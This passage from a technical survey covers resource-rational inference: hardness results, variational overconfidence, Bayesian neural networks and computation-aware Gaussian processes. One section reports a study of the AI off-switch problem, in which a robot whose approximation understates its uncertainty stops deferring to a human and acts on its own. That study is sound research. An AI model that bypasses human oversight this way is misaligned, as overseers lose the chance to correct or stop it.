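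Designers can also restrict the problem. They can use a network with bounded tree-width, group a sensor's readings into a hundred categories, or have the agent refuse to answer some questions. This is probably the most useful lesson of the hardness results, but a simpler network may omit a real dependency, like the one between the patient's repeated tests. Fast, exact inference would then still give a wrong answer.

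The rarity of hard cases is also a weaker defense if someone else chooses the signals. Liu suggests that a sender might deliberately make information hard to extract, and leaves open how much an adversary could gain from this. A designer can reasonably ignore contrived formulas if the system will read honest weather data, but has less reason to assume that difficult cases are accidental if it will read financial disclosures.

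### Who picks the costs and the candidates

Even where good approximations exist, the analysis has to compare them. Lieder and Griffiths leave the candidates, their costs and the value of accuracy to the analyst. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 100 points and that a designer is considering three methods:

| Method | Chance of a correct answer | Time |
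|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 60% | 1 second |
| Moderate search | 75% | 5 seconds |
| Long search | 80% | 12 seconds |

Without a table of stored answers, the moderate search is best if each second of delay loses between about 0.7 and 3.75 points, a fairly wide range that makes the recommendation seem robust. If the designer adds a table that is right 72% of the time and takes half a second, the moderate search is never best, so a designer who hadn't thought of the table would have been confident in the wrong method. The long search is then best if the penalty is less than 0.7 points per second, and the table is best otherwise.

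Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that the usual range of methods is too narrow in this way. Researchers typically look only for the best way to approximate an ideal Bayesian solution, most often by sampling. But a non-Bayesian heuristic can sometimes do better with the same resources, and approximating can even take more work than an exact calculation. Davis also objects to fixing how the agent represents its uncertainty before choosing an algorithm, because the best algorithm depends on the representation.

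Davis's running example is an observer who watches someone walk through a shopping mall and predicts their next step. A standard Bayesian model assumes the walker has a hidden goal, such as a shop, and at each step moves towards it or, with some small probability, in a random direction. The observer infers the goal from the steps so far and uses it to predict the next one. An observer who only needs the next step could instead store how often people turn left at each corner. That would be much quicker, but the counts would be of little use after a shop moved, or if someone asked where the walker was going. Davis therefore wants to choose representations and algorithms together, for agents that face many kinds of task. This is a sensible correction, but it makes the optimization much larger.

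Like the set of available methods, the penalty for a method's use of resources isn't fixed. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, object that resource-rational analysis can't capture competition between processes for shared resources. The penalty for using a second of processor time depends on what else needs the processor, so separate analyses of planning and perception could each recommend a method that is feasible only if the other process uses very little processor time.

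In psychology, the freedom to adjust costs also makes the theory hard to refute, since a researcher who tries enough combinations may find one that makes almost any behavior look rational. Critics of Lieder and Griffiths have supported this objection with cases where people update in the wrong direction. Some religious believers, for example, become more confident in their faith after accepting evidence against it. Limited computation doesn't obviously explain this, and the tempered rule in the previous section can't produce it, because that rule shrinks the weight of the evidence but never makes it negative.

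A second example is the size–weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect larger objects to weigh more. A Bayesian model can reproduce the illusion if it estimates volume and density separately, with suitable priors for each, and then multiplies them. This may be the right explanation, but it changes the assumed model and does not involve limits on computation.

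*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends revising assumptions after a failure. Astronomers who used Newton's theory of gravity treated gaps between predicted and observed orbits as clues to details they had left out, and each correction exposed smaller gaps to investigate. Similarly, a gap between optimal and actual behavior can point to an unknown limit on the mind, which researchers can add to the next model. This works only if each new limit also leads to predictions that could fail. A designer can use the same procedure when a system runs slower than predicted, but it won't help her decide how much accuracy is worth.

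### Acting well and believing accurately

Philosophers raise a different problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how to count the resources used. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, argues that the mind could use an approximation to Bayes' rule without being even approximately rational in the Bayesian sense. Epistemic rationality is about forming accurate beliefs from evidence. Resource rationality depends on utility, so it is a form of instrumental rationality, which is about achieving one's goals. Levy concludes that its advocates have changed the question and left open whether we are epistemically rational.

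Levy's main example is intuitive physics. In a leading model, people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a few noisy simulations in their heads, perhaps three to seven. But in experiments, people sometimes rate a combination of events, such as the tower falling and the red blocks landing in front of the blue ones, as more likely than the tower falling. This is incoherent, since the combination can't happen unless the tower falls. Supporters of the model suggest that people save effort by simulating only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may be how people think, but denies that it makes their probabilities rational.

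He also proposes that we normally call something an approximation when someone deliberately uses it as an easier way to get an answer, or when it comes close to the correct answer. He thinks the mind's shortcuts usually meet neither condition. Software fits the description better because its designer chooses a shortcut deliberately, but this doesn't make the result close to the exact posterior. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate after 10,000 samples doesn't show that it is accurate when an engineer stops it after five.

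Levy would keep exact Bayesian inference as the ideal, if only to measure how far other methods fall short of it. This seems right for the probabilities that an agent reports. A resource-rational choice can justify spending less time on a belief, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. A designer who scores the agent on its stated probabilities must still decide which questions to score and how much each one matters.

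### Moving the choice to the designer

Another difficulty is the regress of choosing how to choose, which Russell and Subramanian discuss as a problem for what they call metalevel rationality, in which an agent finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. A chess program of this kind would examine whichever lines of play lead to the best move it can find before time runs out. But identifying those lines may be harder than finding a good move. Dropping the time limit doesn't help either, because a program that always finds the right move eventually may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

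Under bounded optimality, the designer chooses the program, so she can spread the effort of choosing over many decisions. Suppose an hour of testing identifies a method that saves a hundredth of a second per decision. The testing would be absurd for a single decision, but after 360,000 decisions it has saved as much time as it took. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer for people, with evolution, learning and cognitive development in place of the designer. They add that keeping a separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources, partly because it is hard to select among them, so even a resource-rational mind might need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

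The reply is stronger for artificial agents because their designers can measure much of what psychologists have to infer. They can time each candidate method on the actual hardware, record its memory use, and compare its answers with exact ones on small problems. In the anchoring experiments, by contrast, researchers often had to infer the relative effort of a mental step from people's answers.

Sometimes a designer doesn't need to know the time constraints precisely. Russell and Subramanian describe programs that meet a weaker, asymptotic version of bounded optimality whatever those constraints are. Repeatedly doubling a time limit shows how this is possible. Suppose a method gives better answers with more time but needs its time limit in advance. The agent can run it with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, keeping the latest answer. If an unexpected deadline arrives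 after 20 seconds, the agent has the eight-second answer. The last completed run always had more than a quarter of the total time, so with a computer four times as fast, the agent would do at least as well as if it had known the deadline and used the original computer.

This protects the agent against an unknown deadline but not against a poor choice of method, and several of the critics' questions remain. Timing a program doesn't measure how much a second's delay harms a patient. The designer can't search every program the machine could run, so the menu still depends on which ones she thinks of. Moving the optimization to her frees the agent from the regress, but she still has to judge when to stop testing, with no guarantee that the next candidate won't be much better.

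The tests also assume that the agent's real problems will resemble the test problems. A program that is best on the test problems may do badly if the real ones have different dependencies, or if someone makes them hard on purpose. Bounded optimality also doesn't make hard problems easier. If a signal is hard enough, even the best program for a given machine may do no better than repeating the prior.

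## Variational and neural-network posteriors that come out overconfident

Instead of sampling from the posterior, variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to it. The resulting point estimates are often good, but the usual version makes an agent too sure of each quantity it estimates. Neural networks have so many parameters that they require even rougher approximations, and the methods differ widely in how good their probabilities are.

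### How a variational fit works

If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the chosen family and $p$ the exact posterior, the fit is

$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The algorithm can do this without knowing $p$. Apart from a constant, the divergence equals the average of $\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\theta,y)$ over draws from $q$, where $p(\theta,y)$ is the prior times the likelihood. An optimizer adjusts $q$ until this average stops falling. But the constant is unknown, so the final value doesn't reveal how close the fit is, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Yes, but Did It Work?*

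The family determines both how much computation the approximation takes and what errors it makes. The most common choice is a factorized family, which treats all parameters as independent, so no amount of optimization can recover the correlations between them. If each parameter gets a bell curve, the family needs two numbers per parameter, or about 152,000 for a small neural network with 76,106 weights. Allowing every pair of weights to be correlated would add about 2.9 billion more.

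### Why the fit is too narrow

The divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is an average over $q$, so it heavily penalizes giving probability to values that are nearly impossible under $p$ but barely penalizes missing values that are plausible under $p$. The fitted $q$ therefore tends to be narrower than the posterior $p$. The opposite direction, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, measures the expected loss in log score, so it is better suited to someone who relies on the stated probabilities. Designers usually minimize $D(q\,\|\,p)$ because averaging over a simple $q$ is easy, while averaging over $p$ requires the posterior they are trying to avoid computing.

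Suppose the exact posterior for two parameters is a bell curve in which each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. For a factorized fit with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, the part of the divergence that depends on them is

$$\frac12\sum_i\Big(s_i^2\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}-\ln s_i^2\Big),$$

where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

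$$s_i^2=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}=1-0.9^2=0.19.$$

The fit keeps only 19% of each parameter's variance, which is what would remain if the agent already knew the other parameter. *Beyond prediction* shows that, for bell curves, this 2015 paper's formula never gives more than the true variance, and equals it only for a parameter that is uncorrelated with all the others.

A nominal 95% interval from this factorized fit extends 0.85 on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, and contains the true value about 61% of the time. The agent gives a 1.1% chance that a parameter is more than 1 above its mean, when the correct answer is 15.9%. The mean is correct, so an agent that only needs a best estimate loses nothing by using this fit, which is then the resource-rational choice if it is faster.

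Reversing the divergence restores the correct variances but not the correlation. The table gives the true coverage of nominal 95% intervals for one parameter, the sum of the two parameters, and their difference.

| Fit | Variance of each parameter | One parameter | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Factorized, minimizing $D(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.19 | 61% | 46% | 99% |
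| Factorized, correct overall spread | 0.44 | 80% | 65% | over 99% |
| Factorized, minimizing $D(p\,\|\,q)$ | 1.00 | 95% | 84% | over 99% |

The fit in the third row matches the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the joint spread of both parameters. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no factorized fit to a correlated posterior can match more than one of three things: each parameter's variance, each parameter's variance when all the others are known, and this determinant. The best fit therefore depends on which of these people will ask about.

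For bell curves, Margossian and colleagues rank several divergences by the variances they produce. Rényi divergences give variances between those from the two directions of KL divergence. One of them always matches the determinant, but which one depends on the posterior's correlations, which the designer may not know. Divergences that compare the slopes of the log densities give variances outside the KL range, which can be zero or infinite.

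*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) explains why a single measure of spread can make the usual fit look better than it is. In the example, narrowing both parameters multiplies the determinant by 0.036, but dropping the correlation multiplies it by 5.3. The net factor is 0.19 because the second error partly offsets the first.

### Two checks on a fit

Simulation-based calibration can reveal this kind of overconfidence. For each simulated truth and data set, the designer draws, say, 99 samples from the fit and counts how many fall below the truth. If the fit is exact, the truth is effectively one more draw from the same distribution, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

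After many repetitions, she plots a histogram of the counts. According to *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, fits that are too narrow produce a U shape, because the true value often falls above or below nearly all the samples. Fits that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and fits that are off-center produce a slope. If every simulated data set led to a posterior like the one in the example, 47% of the true values would fall in the lowest or highest 5% of ranks, instead of 10%.

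The check can take far more computation than the fit. The same paper recommends about 20 simulated data sets per bar, so a histogram with 20 bars needs 400 data sets. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that the designer has to run inference on each one. If one fit takes 16 minutes, 400 fits take more than four days.

Each histogram also tests only one quantity. In the example, the fit that minimizes $D(p\,\|\,q)$ would pass for each parameter and fail only if the designer also tested the sum. For the same reason, widening each parameter's interval until its coverage is right, an approach similar to that of Cai and colleagues, would still leave the sum's interval with 84% coverage. A method that ignores the data can also pass the rank test, so *GenSBI* (2026), a software library for inference from simulators, combines it with three others. One of these trains a classifier to distinguish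 true parameters from posterior draws, given the data. This test could detect a method that always returns the prior.

Yao and colleagues propose a check that uses the data actually observed. The designer draws parameter values from the fit and gives each the importance weight $p(\theta,y)/q(\theta)$. If the fit is too narrow, a few draws from its edges get very large weights. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (about 95 of 1,000) and reports its shape parameter, $\hat k$. Yao and colleagues consider the fit close enough to the posterior if $\hat k$ is below 0.5, still useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. When $\hat k$ is low, they recommend using the weights to correct the fit's estimates, after smoothing the largest ones as *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes.

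For two positively correlated parameters with bell-curve posteriors, the theoretical value of $k$ for the usual fit equals their correlation. The example therefore has a $k$ of 0.9, and the check correctly rejects it. But at a correlation of 0.69 the fit would pass, even though its 95% intervals would contain the truth only about 84% of the time. The fit that minimizes $D(p\,\|\,q)$ has a $k$ of 0.47, which counts as good, but its interval for the sum is too narrow. The thresholds indicate whether reweighting will work, so a designer shouldn't report the unweighted probabilities just because a fit passes.

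*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from experiments. In one comparison, a fit with a $\hat k$ of 0.40 was less accurate than another with 0.55. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) applied the check to estimates of distances to exploding stars, and the errors didn't seem to correlate with $\hat k$ there either. Yao and colleagues add that $\hat k$ tends to rise with the number of parameters, which makes the check hard to pass for a large neural network. They also offer a less demanding rank test, which looks only for lopsided histograms. A fit that is well centered but too narrow can pass this test, so it is appropriate if the agent will report only a best estimate.

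### Neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The agent predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from this distribution, and the average is less confident where their outputs differ.

Several methods approximate the distribution. The Laplace approximation trains one network and puts a bell curve around its weights, whose width depends on how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights change. Variational methods usually fit a factorized bell curve. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions, without specifying a posterior. Markov chains sample the exact posterior if they run long enough.

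Researchers used to disagree about whether that posterior was worth sampling. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that networks predicted better after they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power greater than 1. A penalty on updating leads to the opposite kind of tempering, which gives evidence less weight. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, then ran very long chains on hundreds of specialized processors. Their unsharpened posteriors beat ordinary training and deep ensembles, and they attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. But the same posteriors did surprisingly badly on images unlike the training data, even though they were closer approximations.

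Those chains required too much computation for ordinary use. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, report that sampling now takes much less computation for small networks. They trained the network with 76,106 weights to sort photographs into ten categories and started the chains from already trained networks. In the table, log scores closer to zero are better.

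| Method | Accuracy | Log score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 78.5% | −1.67 | 12.9 |
| Factorized variational | 71.3% | −0.84 | 15.8 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 82.2% | −0.53 | 11.6 |
| 10 Markov chains | 82.7% | −0.51 | 14.4 |

The Laplace approximation chose the right category more often than the variational fit, but its probabilities were much worse. If it had always given 78.5% to its chosen category and divided the rest equally, its log score would have been −0.99. Its stated probabilities therefore can't have been well calibrated, although the score doesn't show whether they were too high or too low. Kobialka and colleagues report no direct measure of calibration, and log scores depend on both calibration and sharpness.

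They also compared chains and ensembles given the same computing time. On a data set of airfoil noise, running 10 chains took as long as training 125 separate networks. The chains' log score was 0.77, against 0.03 for the ensemble, and their typical prediction error was half as large. (Log scores can be positive for continuous quantities.) On a small set of radar measurements, a single chain beat an ensemble of 8,000 networks, even though the ensemble used nearly 1,000 times as much computation.

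Kobialka and colleagues attribute the success of sampling to the redundancy of large networks. When a network has more neurons than it needs, many settings of its weights give the same predictions. As neurons are added, the distribution of each weight becomes smoother and more like the prior. This should make the posterior easier to explore, rather than breaking it into isolated peaks that trap a chain.

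It is less clear how far this extends to bigger networks, because the networks in the airfoil and radar tests were far smaller than the image classifier. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still calls ensembles the empirical state of the art for large models, where long chains aren't feasible, but notes that training and storing ensembles takes a lot of computation and memory. Ensembles also did well in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), which tested networks that predict how atoms interact. With little training data, calibration deteriorated more in two kinds of variational network than in ensembles. The variational networks sometimes trained faster but were substantially slower to make predictions.

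*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis, says that Bayesian deep learning has fallen short of its promise and generally performs worse than standard methods at scale. It proposes a posterior that needs fewer computational resources because it varies the weights only in directions that leave predictions on the training data roughly unchanged. Networks drawn from this posterior make similar predictions on familiar inputs, but their predictions can differ on new ones. The thesis reports better calibration than several established methods with the same memory, so sampling every direction in weight space may be unnecessary.

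### Deciding whether to defer to a human

An approximation that leaves out uncertainty can also change what an agent does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but has to learn it from the human's choices. The robot can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off, which keeps things as they are. The human sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the two options are about equally good.

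In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues drew a utility function at random and generated 30 noisy choices from it. The robot then estimated the utility with one of four methods, listed here from the least computation to the most:

- a point estimate, which keeps only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would;
- the Laplace approximation;
- expectation propagation, which fits a bell curve by matching means and variances;
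- a skewed Gaussian process, which keeps the posterior's asymmetric shape but requires sampling.

The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three methods led to fairly similar decisions, with the skewed process closest to optimal.

The reason is simple. Let $a$ be the utility of the plan and $b$ the utility of doing nothing. A robot that is certain of both can get the larger one by acting on its own. If it defers, the human chooses the plan with some probability $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the expected utility is

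$$\pi a+(1-\pi)b,$$

which is below the larger of $a$ and $b$ unless they are equal. In the robot's view, the human can only add mistakes. An uncertain robot has something to gain, because the human's choice carries information about which option is better.

Suppose the robot expects the plan to be 0.5 better than doing nothing, and the human's judgment of each option has random error with variance 1. Acting immediately is worth 0.50. If the robot's uncertainty about the plan's advantage has variance 1, deferring is worth 0.53, so the robot should defer. If an approximation shrinks that variance to 0.19, deferring appears to be worth only 0.36, and the robot acts on its own. It would make the same decision if it had no uncertainty at all, since deferring would then appear to be worth 0.32.

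If the human never makes mistakes, the robot studied by Benavoli and colleagues is indifferent between deferring and taking the better action. Even a small penalty for consulting the human then makes it stop deferring, so they advise against penalizing communication with the robot. They interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a stronger description than necessary, since the simulated robot just chooses another action.

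Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't use models that ignore uncertainty. Their argument supports this for an agent that defers only when deferring raises its expected utility, though a designer could also require deference by a fixed rule. The simulations are also favorable in that the robot knows the distribution from which the utilities were drawn, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice. With a wrong prior, even a robot using the skewed process could be too confident to defer.

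### Putting computation into the objective

Benavoli and colleagues rank the four methods by computation but don't subtract a penalty for it from the robot's utility. With a large enough penalty, the point estimate might win, and the small differences among the other three suggest that the Laplace approximation would often offer the best trade-off. Kobialka and colleagues come closer to weighing computation against its benefits by equalizing computing time, but they don't include a penalty for that time either.

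Their image results show how the analysis might go. The ensemble trained faster than the Laplace and variational fits and scored better, so it beats both however heavily training time is weighted. The chains took 2.8 minutes longer than the ensemble but classified about 5 more images correctly per 1,000, which would mean about 5,000 fewer errors for a system that classifies a million images.

However, this ranking leaves out the computation each prediction requires. Each chain produced 100 sampled networks, so averaging all of them means running 1,000 networks per image, compared with 10 for the ensemble. A Laplace approximation can sometimes produce its probabilities from a single run. The ranking could therefore reverse for a phone app that has to answer instantly.

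Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, in their work on generalized variational inference, offer a framework that at least acknowledges limited computation. They argue that ordinary Bayesian updating assumes a sound prior, a correct model of the data and unlimited computing power, and that real problems often violate all three. Their alternative chooses

$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i\ell(\theta,y_i)\Big]+D(q\,\|\,q_0)\Big),$$

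where $q_0$ is the prior, $\ell$ measures how badly a parameter value fits each observation, and $D$ can be any suitable divergence. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is KL divergence and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, the answer is the exact posterior. Restricting $\mathcal{Q}$ gives standard variational inference.

The designer can choose a different loss to reduce the influence of outliers, or a different divergence to get wider distributions. This may reduce overconfidence, but she is then no longer trying to match the exact posterior, so she has to check calibration separately. The objective accounts for computation only through $\mathcal{Q}$, which limits the distributions the agent can use. It has no term for running time, so optimizing it can identify the best factorized fit but not whether adding correlations would be worth the extra computation.

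## Gaussian processes that widen their error bars for unfinished computation

A factorized variational fit is too narrow partly because its variance doesn't reflect what the agent left out. In Gaussian process regression, a widely used model, the agent can add the missing uncertainty back. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) stop an exact calculation early and treat the unfinished part of the answer as another unknown, which adds variance they call computational uncertainty.

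### Predicting with a Gaussian process

Suppose an agent has temperature readings from some weather stations and wants to estimate the temperature somewhere between them. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, which here are possible temperature maps. Under this prior, the temperatures at any set of places have a joint Gaussian distribution. A function $k$, called the kernel, gives the covariance between the temperatures at any two places, which is usually high when the places are close together.

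Let $y$ be the readings at $n$ places $X$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the prior mean be zero. The posterior at a new place $x$ is a bell curve with mean and variance

$$\mu_*(x)=k(x,X)\,\hat K^{-1}y,\qquad k_*(x,x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\hat K^{-1}k(X,x).$$

Here $k(x,X)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the $n$ stations, and $\hat K$ is the matrix of covariances between the stations, with $\sigma^2$ added along its diagonal. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the data remove.

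To use these formulas, the agent has to solve $\hat Kv=y$, a system of $n$ equations, for the weights $v$. The usual exact method takes time proportional to $n^3$, so ten times as many readings take a thousand times as long.

### Stopping the solver early

Wenger and colleagues solve the equations in steps and keep a probability distribution over the weights as they go. At each step, the agent picks a direction, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and uses it to combine the $n$ equations into one. It then updates its distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule. After $i$ steps with directions $S$, the agent has a partial inverse,

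$$C_i=S\,(S^{\top}\hat K S)^{-1}S^{\top},$$

and uses it in place of the exact one:

$$\mu_i(x)=k(x,X)\,C_i\,y,\qquad k_i(x,x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,C_i\,k(X,x).$$

With no steps, $C_0$ is zero and the formulas return the prior. After $n$ steps in independent directions, $C_n$ equals $\hat K^{-1}$ and they return the exact posterior. In between, the variance is

$$k_i(x,x)=k_*(x,x)+k(x,X)\,(\hat K^{-1}-C_i)\,k(X,x).$$

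The first term is the uncertainty that would remain after a full calculation, and the second is the computational uncertainty. The agent can't calculate either term alone without the exact inverse, but the inverse cancels when it adds them. Each step takes time proportional to $n^2$.

For example, suppose stations A and B measure how far the temperature is above normal. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prior covariance is 0.5 between the stations and 0.8 between either station and the midpoint. Then

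$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

If A reads 1 degree and B reads 2, the exact estimate at the midpoint is 1.37 degrees, with a variance of 0.269. If the agent takes only one step, in the direction $(1,0)$, it uses A's equation alone. The only nonzero entry of $C_1$ is then $1/1.25=0.8$. The estimate is $0.8\times0.8\times1=0.64$ degrees, and the variance is $1-0.8^2\times0.8=0.488$. The computational uncertainty is the difference between the two variances, $0.488-0.269=0.219$.

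If the agent reported the one-step estimate with the exact variance, its nominal 95% intervals would contain the true temperature only 85% of the time. With the wider variance, they contain it 95% of the time if the prior and the noise model are right. This is because, as Wenger and colleagues note, stopping early amounts to exact Bayesian updating on a few combinations of the readings, which in this case means ignoring station B.

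The choice of direction matters a great deal, as the variances in this example show:

| Computation | Variance at the midpoint | Variance at station B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One step, A only | 0.488 | 0.800 |
| One step, A and B added together | 0.269 | 0.357 |
| Two steps (exact posterior) | 0.269 | 0.190 |

Adding the two equations gives the exact answer at the midpoint in one step, because the best estimate there depends only on the sum of the readings. At station B the agent would still gain from a second step.

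Wenger and colleagues also prove a worst-case guarantee. For any place $x$ without a station,

$$\sup_{\|g\|\le1}\big(g(x)-\mu_i^{g}(x)\big)^2=k_i(x,x)+\sigma^2,$$

where $g$ is a possible temperature map with the noise included, and $\mu_i^{g}$ is the estimate the agent would compute from readings of $g$. The norm $\|g\|$ is large for maps that fit the kernel badly. Among maps with a norm of at most 1, the squared error therefore never exceeds the combined variance plus the noise variance, and it can get as close to that limit as we like. Exact Gaussian processes have the same guarantee with their own, smaller variance. But a map with a norm of 3 could have a squared error nine times as large, and the agent doesn't know the norm of the real map, so the theorem alone can't tell it how wide to make an interval in degrees.

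### Choosing what to compute

The main competitors are inducing-point methods, which summarize the data by the function's values at a smaller set of chosen points. They can be very fast, but a common version, SVGP, can be overconfident at those points when there are no data nearby. Wenger and colleagues gave SVGP and their own method the same inducing points on benchmark data sets with up to about 57,000 training points. With more than a few inducing points, their method predicted better on every data set. It also took more computation, because its running time grows with the square of the number of data points, while SVGP's grows linearly.

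*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this disadvantage by choosing the directions more carefully. The paper uses entropy to measure the overall spread of the posterior at the training points. For a fixed number of steps, the directions that minimize this entropy are the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. These are the patterns along which the function varies most under the prior. In the example with two stations, the leading eigenvector is the sum of A and B. But on a large data set, finding the eigenvectors takes as much computation as finding the exact posterior.

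They therefore settle for directions that need less computation. They divide the data into 512 blocks and learn one weighted combination of the readings in each block while also fitting the kernel's settings. Because each reading appears in only one combination, the running time on parallel hardware grows in proportion to the amount of data. The table compares this method's log scores with those of the better of two inducing-point methods on each data set. Higher scores are better.

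| Data set | Training points | Learned directions | Best inducing-point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Bike | 15,642 | 2.44 | 3.02 |
| Protein | 41,157 | −0.83 | −0.84 |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Road | 391,387 | 0.29 | −0.15 |
| Power | 1,844,352 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The large gain is on Road, where the typical prediction error also fell from 0.277 to 0.159 and both methods took just over two hours. On Power, the new method took about four and a half hours and SVGP about five. SVGP and the other inducing-point method had 1,024 inducing points, twice the number of learned directions. But on Bike, an inducing-point method was clearly better and took less than a third of the time. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the point in training where each method did best on the test data.

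Wenger and colleagues also checked calibration on Power, and the coverage of their 95% intervals was closer to 95% than SVGP's. They guarantee against overconfidence by showing that their variance is never below the exact variance, but this holds only when the kernel's settings are fixed in advance. In this test the method learned the settings from the data, so the coverage result is more relevant evidence than the guarantee.

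This method trades off entropy against computation, but it is not yet a full resource-rational analysis. The designer still sets the number of directions by hand, and entropy includes uncertainty about every training point, even when that uncertainty doesn't affect a decision. Wenger and colleagues hope to choose directions for a particular task in future work.

### When the error bars are too wide

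A common way to choose directions is the conjugate gradient method, a solver that usually gets close to the solution in far fewer than $n$ steps. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, point out that the resulting error bars are too wide, sometimes dramatically so. They should be wider than the exact posterior's, because the estimate is worse, but they are wider than the estimate's errors justify.

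This happens because conjugate gradients compute their directions from the readings, while the variance formula assumes the directions don't depend on them. With two stations, the first direction is the vector of readings, $(1,2)$. One step gives an estimate of 1.45 at the midpoint, close to the exact 1.37. The squared difference is 0.007, but the computational variance is 0.033. Over many pairs of readings drawn from the model, the squared error in the weights averages only 16% of what the solver's distribution implies, so the error bars for the unfinished computation are about 2.5 times too wide. The worst-case theorem still holds here, but it gives only an upper limit on the error, which can be far above the typical error.

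Hegde and colleagues use a definition of calibration that applies to any solver whose output is a bell curve. Draw the true solution $v^*$ from the prior and run the solver, which returns an estimate $\bar v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The solver is calibrated if

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar v-v^*)\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

so that its errors, measured in units of its own error bars, follow a standard bell curve. If $\Sigma$ gives some direction zero variance, the error in that direction must be exactly zero. The definition requires $\Sigma$ not to depend on the readings, which already excludes conjugate gradients. Hegde and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a calibrated solver makes the Gaussian process's predictions calibrated too, as long as its prior and noise model are correct.

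Their remedy is Gauss–Seidel, an old solver that goes through the equations in order and solves each one for a single weight, using the latest values of the others. Each sweep multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix $M$ that depends only on $\hat K$. If the initial error has covariance $\Sigma_0$, the error after $m$ sweeps has covariance $M^m\Sigma_0(M^m)^{\top}$, and the solver returns exactly this matrix. With two stations, one sweep reduces the variance at the midpoint to 0.304, which equals the average squared error of the prediction.

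Hegde and colleagues tested the solvers with simulation-based calibration, using 400 training points, five steps and 1,000 simulated data sets. The conjugate gradient histogram had a hump in the middle, which indicates overly wide distributions, and a test rejected the hypothesis that its ranks were evenly spread ($p=0.008$). The ranks were consistent with an even spread for Gauss–Seidel ($p=0.67$) and for a solver with random directions ($p=0.68$). The random solver was slow to reach a good estimate. Gauss–Seidel was more accurate than conjugate gradients at first, but eventually became less accurate.

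They also tried global temperature data with 64,700 training points and 100 held-out places, where the theory gives no guarantee. The test again showed no significant miscalibration for Gauss–Seidel ($p=0.47$). This is encouraging, but a test with 100 places could easily miss a modest error.

Gauss–Seidel takes more computation than conjugate gradients when the agent makes many predictions, and it must run again for each new set of prediction points. Hegde and colleagues recommend Gauss–Seidel when the agent runs only a few steps and makes only a few predictions. After many steps, the computational uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty from limited data, so its miscalibration matters less.

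### Calibrated solvers that converge faster

This leaves designers with a trade-off, since the solvers that approach the answer fastest tend to have the wrong error bars. *Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) calls this a calibration–convergence trade-off. Its main theorem widens the choice of calibrated solvers by covering every solver with two properties. First, each step multiplies the current estimate by a matrix and adds a vector, neither of which depends on that estimate. Second, a solver that has reached the solution stays there. The argument is essentially the one for Gauss–Seidel.

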